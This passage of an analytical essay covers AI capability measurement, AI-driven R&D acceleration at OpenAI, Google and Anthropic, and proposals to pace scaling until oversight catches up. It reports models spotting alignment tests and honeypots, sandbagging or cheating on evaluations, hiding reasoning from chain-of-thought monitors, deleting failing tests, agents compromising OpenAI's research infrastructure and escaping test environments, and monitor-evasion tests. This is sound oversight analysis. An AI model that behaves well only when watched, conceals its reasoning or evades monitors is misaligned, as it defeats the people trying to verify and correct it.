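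The gap is real, but part of it comes from different ways of counting time. METR measures how long a task would take a skilled newcomer, while an employee who knows the codebase may need a fraction of that. If a newcomer takes five times as long as the employee, OpenAI's 16 minutes become 80 by METR's measure, and the factor of 33 drops to about 7. The horizons Naam uses are also inferred from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly by METR. Even so, a sevenfold difference would matter a lot to anyone using the chart to predict when AI will take over a particular job.

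### Tasks that need judgement

The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also included work that a program can't score. METR wanted to know whether models could take over AI research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the same question.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design may clear METR's bar and still not be good enough for its researchers to use. The findings suggest that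 models are still poor at this work but are improving.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Redwood Research's benchmark LMCA similarly compares the scores that models and experts give to more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. This makes a vague skill measurable, but only up to the experts' level, because a model with better judgement would lose marks wherever it rightly disagreed with them.

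METR has only a few tasks like these, so it can't work out a doubling time for judgement. METR's Matt Putz said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects their trends to remain difficult to establish.

### Paid work judged by people

Evaluators can measure progress without automatic scoring if they pay people to judge the results. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did this for the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

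So in 13 months, the best agents went from matching a professional on 2.5% of projects to matching one on 40%. This is strong evidence that evaluators can measure progress on work that has no automatic check, although doing so takes more human time and gives them fewer results.

A model that succeeds on freelance projects can still fall short as an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard it expects of its staff, including the two strongest models on its capability index. Missing context may be part of the reason, since employers often don't write down what they want, as a freelancer's client has to.

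### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-scored test can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently because of it. Capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests check whether it behaves as its developers intend. Alignment tests often use honeypots, which are situations where the model can misbehave while apparently unobserved.

In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor of METR had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a honeypot.

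This could seriously weaken alignment tests. A model might misbehave when unobserved but behave well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, it has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten in a row, but if it recognises 95%, the chance rises to 60%. A trustworthy model would also pass all ten, so at the higher rate the results would barely help distinguish the two.

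METR found that models can recognise these tests. This doesn't prove that they behave better because of it, but evaluators can't easily rule that out as an explanation for good results. More realistic tests would help, as would watching how models behave in actual use.

Capability scores are less vulnerable to models recognising tests, because a model can't produce a correct proof just by knowing that it is being tested. It could deliberately do badly, which would make the score too low, or cheat by getting the score without doing the task. METR uses both software and people to look for such cheating, which is one reason an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. Recognising tests therefore weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of capability, so it limits how far people can rely on models more than it limits what the models can do.

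### Training on work that is hard to score

Poor evaluation may also hold back the models themselves, depending on how scoring errors affect RL. Suppose a grader classifies each answer correctly 80% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. Good answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.2, so the difference between them is 0.6 instead of 1. Training still pushes the model in the right direction, but it needs roughly $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many attempts to get an equally clear signal.

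Consistent grading errors are worse than random ones, which laboratories can make up for with more computing power. If the grader prefers long, confident answers whether or not they are right, training will make the model's answers longer and more confident, and more attempts will only reinforce the bias. To fix it, laboratories need better graders.

Some tasks are also hard to score because their results arrive slowly. A program can check a maths answer in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction was a good idea. By then, the laboratory has only one score, for a model that is several generations out of date.

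Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, because verifiability is a matter of degree and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. On Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. On LMCA, models would match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. He also cites a benchmark of research taste, in which models design experiments to reach a goal with as little compute as possible. Progress on that benchmark accelerated around the start of 2026.

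All these examples come from tasks that somebody found a way to score. A test that measures research taste by counting compute turns part of it into a checkable problem, which a laboratory could train on directly. The examples are good evidence that many supposedly unverifiable tasks can be scored, but much weaker evidence about tasks that still have no good score. Any benchmark meant to provide stronger evidence about those tasks would have to create a score for them. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing might be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

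Still, the speed-up that Epoch AI found in programming and maths fits the view that scoring matters, though it isn't a clean test because laboratories had also deliberately targeted those subjects. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index shows that progress doesn't require an automatic check, at least where a person can judge the finished work. The argument that training depends on evaluation is strongest for work whose value takes months to appear, such as choosing what to research. With more chips, a laboratory could try more ideas at once, but it would still have to wait to learn which were good.

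## How far human work limits AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies probably use agents for research more heavily than anyone else. If people's time for directing agents and checking their work now limits progress, the effect should appear at these companies first. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published accounts of how much AI was speeding up their research, and Anthropic let METR examine the speed-up in its own research. The three accounts at first appear to conflict. OpenAI's agents had doubled the share of research tasks they could finish alone, Google had found no significant speed-up, and METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

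### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes using an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and excludes those with uncertain outcomes. In a November update, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October without help, up from 23% in March.

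That average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users. Someone monitoring a run mostly watches for known signs of trouble, such as a sudden jump in the loss. Inference code must be both correct and very fast across many chips, which probably makes it much harder to get right.

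OpenAI's counting method could bias the success rate in either direction. It leaves out work with no clear outcome, where agents are likely to do worst, and this raises the rate. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they tend to choose harder ones as agents improve, which lowers the rate. The rise from 23% to 46% may therefore understate how much the agents improved.

Researchers now use agents heavily. OpenAI reports that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November update $2,400. These figures measure AI use rather than research output. For example, a researcher who sets ten agents on the same problem and keeps one answer uses ten times as much AI to get one result.

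Longer tasks still often needed human help. Over the six months to July, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

### Google's steady pace

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, and found that people remained involved although AI had automated some components. End-to-end means the whole path from an idea to a better model. Google's evidence, as reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), was that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

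A change can count among the 88% even if AI wrote nearly all of its code, as when an engineer tells an agent what to fix and corrects its first attempt. The 88% therefore does not necessarily contradict The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

That share is also a poor measure of speed. Suppose 100 code changes used to take a person ten hours each. AI now makes 12 of them alone, and people contribute to the other 88. If each of those still takes a person ten hours, the staff need 880 hours instead of 1,000 and work 1.14 times as fast. If AI halves that time, they need 440 hours and work 2.3 times as fast. Google's figure would be the same in both cases, so the steady index is better evidence that research didn't speed up.

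Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a month later when he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release (reported in Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of these models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that self-improvement could run without people.

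Both statements can be true. The October report covers work up to Argon, the first of the four models, and the later ones may have benefited more from AI. AI can also be a major factor in progress without making it faster. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, a laboratory that doubles its research output with AI only maintains its old pace. The four models released in five weeks were also variants rather than successive generations. Still, Kavukcuoglu may have overstated AI's contribution, since he was being interviewed about a successful run of products, and he gave no measurement to compare with the index.

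### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR had more access to Anthropic than outside evaluators usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for the eleven weeks ending in late October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that the pace at which Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks had doubled since October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

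The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another possible reason it gives is that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the combined estimate less reliable.

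The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged, could explain the released models alone. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current increase in the pace of research. Readers can't check how it reached this figure, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even researchers who saw it remained unsure.

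METR has been sceptical of such evidence before. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey, didn't adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access and free tokens from the companies. So METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but less than a result that outsiders could check.

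The exact multiple matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes the sensible position that the July models posed low catastrophic risks but had plausibly crossed the early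 warning threshold.

### A late gain from reinforcement learning?

The doubling could instead be a late gain from RL, as nostalgebraist suspects. OpenAI's scores sped up by about as much in 2024 with little help from agents. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, because OpenAI's earlier speed-up is already part of the combined trend, so Anthropic's adds less to it.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, the period nostalgebraist's explanation fits best. They disagree mostly about what kept the pace high in 2026.

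Two pieces of evidence count against RL as the whole explanation for the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which had seen Anthropic's compute figures for each kind of training, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. This counts against the simplest version, in which Anthropic just used more compute for RL, but Anthropic could have designed better training tasks or fixed a flaw in its RL methods without using more. Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which RL can't explain. As with OpenAI's backlog in pretraining, if the doubled rate lasted through 2027, that would count against catching up as the cause.

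### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computer's work has a limited effect on the whole. The same reasoning applies to research:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

$S$ is the overall speed-up, $p$ is the share of the original time that goes to the part AI speeds up, and $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, then

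$$S = \frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} = \frac{1}{0.28} \approx 3.6$$

Suppose a project takes 40 hours, 32 for coding and running experiments and 8 for decisions and checks. If the coding and experiments become ten times faster, they take 3.2 hours, but the decisions and checks still take 8 hours, or 71% of the new total.

| Change | Coding and experiments | Decisions and checks | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
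| None | 32 hours | 8 hours | 1 |
| AI makes the first part 10 times faster | 3.2 hours | 8 hours | 3.6 |
| AI makes it 100 times faster | 0.32 hours | 8 hours | 4.8 |
| AI makes it 10 times faster, and people halve the rest | 3.2 hours | 4 hours | 5.6 |

Once AI has made most of the work ten times faster, halving the human part helps more than making the AI another ten times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make the whole project only five times as fast as it was at the start. The human part has become the bottleneck, as judged by relaxing one factor at a time, although it takes no longer than it did at the start.

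The formula also shows how all three companies' figures can be true. A doubling needs less automation than one might think, because AI only has to make 56% of the work ten times faster. Anthropic could therefore be progressing twice as fast while its agents still fail at many tasks and its staff work full days. If OpenAI's agents could take on 46% of all research and do it ten times faster, the speed-up would be 1.7. (That is only an illustration, since the 46% covers tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over.)

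Google's result is also possible. Suppose writing code takes only 20% of the time between an idea and a better model, and the rest goes to designing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results. AI that makes coding ten times faster would then speed up the whole process by a factor of 1.22. Even if AI wrote nearly every line of code, a speedup that small could easily be undetectable in a noisy capability index.

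Kwa uses similar reasoning to interpret a rise in Anthropic's code output. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before. If coding became instant, researchers would have twice as much time for the other work, so they could at most double their output of useful code. A larger increase means AI has also sped up the other work, or people now write code that wasn't worth writing before. In the second case, a company tests many more ideas, but each one is less likely to matter. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

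Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of each kind of work stays the same. Another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out in 1988 that people with faster machines usually take on bigger problems. A researcher who still spends 32 hours a week on coding and experiments would do ten times as much of that work, but the same amount of deciding and checking. The week's output, counted by volume, would be $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2$, or 8.2 times as large. That is one reason counts of code and experiments can rise much faster than progress. The value of the extra volume depends on whether researchers learn as much from the tenth experiment as from the first, and on whether anyone has time to look at it.

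### Choosing what to try

According to OpenAI, people still choose its research goals and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In September OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents were doing more in every phase than in January, especially technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

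Token counts are a poor measure of how much research planning agents do. A research director may need only one sentence to cancel a project that a hundred people worked on for a year, so planning would account for a small fraction of tokens even if agents did all of it. METR found that models' designs for new evaluations were at best borderline, which is more direct evidence that agents aren't yet good at planning research.

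Choosing ideas well matters more when there are more of them than a laboratory can test. Suppose agents produce 200 ideas a month, 10 of them good, and the laboratory has enough chips to test 20. If it chooses at random, it will find one good idea a month on average. A researcher whose picks are three times as likely to be good will find three with the same chips. Adding agents that produce another 200 ideas of the same quality wouldn't help.

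### Checking what agents produce

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a small example from Google. Engineers left an Argon agent for 11 hours to look for ways to speed up a program of about 205,000 lines. They then shipped two of its optimisations, one of which cut the preparation time for long sessions by about 40%, and rejected four in review. Although the program had nearly 17,000 automatic tests, the engineers still had to judge which changes were worth having.

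If only a third of an agent's proposals are good enough and each takes a person an hour to review, each shipped change takes three hours of review on average. A team running ten such agents can ship ten times as many changes only if it spends ten times as many hours on review. A better model would reduce the review time per shipped change by getting more proposals right. If two thirds were good enough, each shipped change would take an hour and a half.

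Researchers also can't watch everything their agents do. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, so a researcher following them in real time would have to watch about 25 hours of work a day. Researchers therefore check results, samples or other agents' summaries, and can miss anything those checks don't cover.

Agents also take over some of this work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents got better at solving these problems, and one team stopped holding office hours. The human share of research therefore shrinks as agents learn to do more, rather than staying fixed at 20%. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

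Scientists in other fields report something similar. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and they said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

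The survey supports this conclusion only moderately. The scientists estimated their own time savings, which people often do badly, and a backlog can grow because someone has more ideas. A quarter of the scientists reported the opposite. The result may not apply to AI laboratories, because a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, while many AI experiments need only chips and a program. When an AI laboratory has a backlog of untested ideas, the cause is often a shortage of available chips.

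### Waiting for compute

OpenAI also says that compute limits research and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Both the use of agents and the supply of chips had risen, and OpenAI doesn't separate their effects.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the case for chips with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

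$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

In Greenblatt's formula, labour includes the work of both people and AI, and R&D compute is the computing power for testing ideas. With compute fixed, ten times the labour gives $10^{0.55}$, or about 3.5 times the progress, nearly the same as in the Amdahl's law example. A hundredfold increase in labour would give a speed-up of 12.6 by Greenblatt's formula, while the speed-up in the Amdahl's law example can never exceed 5. The results differ because Greenblatt's formula allows people and agents to partly make up for scarce chips, for example by designing smaller experiments, while under Amdahl's law nothing can make up for the slow part.

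Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. If labour and R&D compute both doubled, progress would double. Labour would contribute a factor of 1.46 and compute 1.37, so labour would account for 55% of the speed-up. If, as METR guesses, a fifth of the acceleration had nothing to do with AI, labour's share would fall to 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

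METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle this, since a company can give its researchers more chips for experiments without making its training runs grow faster. But Tadepalli's argument starts from what Anthropic had an incentive to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. The answer also depends on whether one counts AI's indirect effects. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then in one sense AI caused the whole acceleration, but the acceleration would have been smaller without the chips.

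OpenAI's security restrictions on its Astra model come closer to testing whether the company is short of chips or of people and ideas. On 7 August, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If OpenAI had been short of people or ideas rather than chips, many of those processors should have stood idle, but researchers found other work for them within days. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had reported how valuable that work was, because people usually find some use for expensive chips, even if the work has little value.

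METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, and some forecasters have extrapolated from there to fully automated research. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close people's time or the supply of chips came to limiting progress. Under Amdahl's law, this kind of limit should appear gradually. In the 40-hour project, making the coding twice as fast saves 16 hours, the next doubling saves 8, and the one after that saves 4. A company could still be speeding up while each improvement in its agents helped less than the last.

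A failure of control can stop research much more suddenly. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs depended on and restored it with significant new restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI had the chips, researchers and ideas to continue, but it first had to make its training environments and monitoring more secure.

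## Proposals to make further scaling wait for better oversight

OpenAI shut down its training service in July after something had already gone wrong. By the end of 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing to hold back progress in advance, until people got better at monitoring AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the general argument in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up.

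### Why monitoring may be falling behind

An easy way to monitor a reasoning model is to read the reasoning it writes out. An agent about to delete a failing test may write that it will do so, and a second model can search for such sentences. This works only while the reasoning reflects what the model does.

Training could break that link. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards both equally. For example, a model might take 40 shortcuts in 100 tasks and write about 30 of them before training, then take 35 and write about 10 afterwards. The number of shortcuts it wrote about would have fallen by two thirds, but the total by only an eighth. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would overestimate how much the model's behaviour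 had improved.

Developers can avoid that mistake, but better base models bring a second problem. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, according to 机器之心. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning when asked to, a skill that could also help a model hide something.

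Models can also recognise many alignment tests, as METR found, and agents have broken out of test environments. The amount of work to monitor is growing too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If AI systems begin to build their own successors, a fault people miss in one model could carry over to the next.

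These are good reasons for concern, but they don't measure how far oversight lags behind capability. Researchers can plot indices of capability over time, but they have no comparable index for oversight. People may be getting better at monitoring, but more slowly than the models are improving.

### A limit at a loss of 0.70

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

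The first limit could be set at a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's test, the top of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach the limit in about two and a half months.

The milestone could be a test in which outsiders hide 200 acts of sabotage among the records of agents' work. The company's monitors would have to find at least 190 of them while flagging no more than 1% of honest jobs. The limit on false alarms is needed because a monitor that flagged every job would find all 200. Even at 1%, a company whose agents do 100,000 jobs a day would have about 1,000 false alarms to check each day.

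OpenAI can use smaller runs to forecast the final loss of a large training run before starting it. If the forecast is 0.69, it has to shrink the run, end it early or wait. Suppose it waits, and the monitoring team needs eight months to pass the test. For the last five and a half of those months, oversight would be the bottleneck for pretraining, because OpenAI would need better monitoring, not more chips, to get a stronger base model. If the team passed within two months, the limit would cause no delay, and the company could continue toward the next one, perhaps at 0.67.

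*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki named in his own proposal. Losses are hard to compare between laboratories, they are only distantly related to tests a company could act on, they don't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Without knowing that minimum, it is hard to tell how big a step each limit allows. If the minimum is 0.6, lowering the loss from 0.732 to 0.70 achieves about a quarter of the reduction still possible through better training, but only 7% if the minimum is 0.3.

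The comparison problem is easier to solve. Anthropic's strongest internal model has a loss of 0.225, but this was measured on Anthropic's own code, so a limit of 0.70 would be meaningless there. Larsen and his co-authors, who work on AI forecasts and policy at the AI Futures Project, think a third party could easily build a shared test. Until one exists, thezvi would be content to track how loss changes from one model to the next within each company.

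O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that loss can't show what an agent will do with an API key, a code that gives a program access to a service. He would instead test agents in isolated environments, for example on whether they stay within their permissions. The objection would be decisive if a company used a high loss as proof that a model was safe. But Pachocki uses loss to decide when to stop and check, so the safety of his plan depends mostly on the milestone.

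### Why loss and not compute

Existing laws mostly identify frontier models by training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less. Kaplan thinks algorithms are improving so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, even with no limit on its research. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

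Loss falls whether a company adds compute or uses it better, so a limit on loss would be harder to get around by improving efficiency. Pachocki also likes that loss summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before RL begins. It might also reveal abilities that nobody has thought to test.

A limit on loss doesn't solve the other problem with compute thresholds, because it is still a limit on pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (February 2025), Caputo warned that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining would run into trouble as companies turned to reasoning methods.

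### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan raised this objection first in his reply of 4 December. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index.

His second objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. A developer could change how quickly the parameter adjustments shrink at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. Each could raise the measured loss without making the finished model weaker. This would cost the company almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. But a company could get a low score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about it.

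Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch the crude tricks by reading the training code and datasets. Auditors could also train the model briefly to bring out any ability its developer had obscured. But some cases have no clear answer. For example, a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once may be evading the limit, or may just have found a better method.

The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward heavier RL. They could take a small, cheap base model and train it much harder on tasks, or even get around the cap by doing ordinary text prediction during the RL stage. "That may be a more dangerous path," Kaplan writes. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that faulty RL environments contributed to some recent incidents.

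Kaplan supports this with the results of an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. The audit covered four Claude models that went through later training in the same period. From the weakest base model to the strongest, they scored 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2). The strongest scored 16% lower than the weakest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. A larger gap in the evidence is that the audit compared stronger and weaker base models, while Kaplan's warning is about a weak base model with a great deal of extra RL, which none of the four was meant to be.

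He also has to weigh it against the finding that better base models can do more without writing down their reasoning. He answers that the models used as monitors improve with pretraining too. That may be enough if the problem is understanding complicated records, but a stronger monitor still can't read reasoning that the model never wrote.

Both men could be right about the danger each emphasises. Lower loss may make models harder to monitor, and heavier RL may make them more likely to do something a monitor should catch. Larsen and colleagues add that current base models may already be good enough for further RL to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could build smarter systems despite a cap on loss.

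### Progress saved up during a wait

A limit on large training runs doesn't stop researchers from finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call the unused improvements an algorithmic overhang. Suppose OpenAI waited five and a half months at 0.70 while its researchers kept finding improvements at the old rate. Once it had permission, its next model could drop by another 0.07, to about 0.63, and skip the window that worried Pachocki. The unused improvements could also leak to a competitor during the wait. If gw is right about OpenAI's two stalled years, the steep fall in its loss in 2026 was an unplanned example of such a drop after a pause.

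A second limit just below the first would prevent such a large jump. Larsen and colleagues consider other plans better, but they support Pachocki's proposal provided a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, though their support doesn't depend on this. A wait is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good.

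One proposal is to limit the chips that companies use for research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that no more than 15% go to improving capabilities. In their example of a company today, that share is 64%. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting it from 64% to 15% with labour unchanged would nearly halve the speed of progress. Progress would slow further if the cap included the chips that run research agents.

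A company could evade a cap on capability research by calling the research something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore suggest that the definition should err on the side of being too broad. This would make evasion harder, but the cap would also cover some safety research.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

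Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the capability of finished models, using an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI); how well models can evade monitoring in tests designed to test this; and how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people are still involved in it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks AI's share of the work and people's progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

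These measures are closer to what people fear, but the results of some are much harder to interpret. For example, METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to use for enforcing a limit that took effect when research became twice as fast. A test of whether a model can evade monitors also works only if the model performs as well as it can, and a model inclined to evade them would have a reason to fail.

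Kaplan's plan therefore relies on embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees', who can test a company's strongest models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having them, and Anthropic has begun working with some. However, The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI's leaders omitted outside checks from both of their November essays on the subject. A company that judged its own monitoring milestone would face considerable pressure to pass it while its researchers waited for permission to train.

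### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five parts: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and broader powers to pace frontier AI development. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would miss its benefits.

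Amodei's proposed speed limit would have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next. He calls this "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own frontier models, which could be extended over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

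During the wait, researchers keep using the previous model. Anthropic's internal models scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on the company's own index, so a 60-day wait in November would have left its staff with a model 4.5 points weaker. If that made research 10% slower, the wait would set research back by six days. If the new model were so much better that research ran at half speed without it, the setback would be 30 days. The rule therefore slows progress most when each model is much better than the last, which is when Amodei wants progress to slow.

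Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the rule to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and the 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

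| Proposal | What has to wait | What can continue | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
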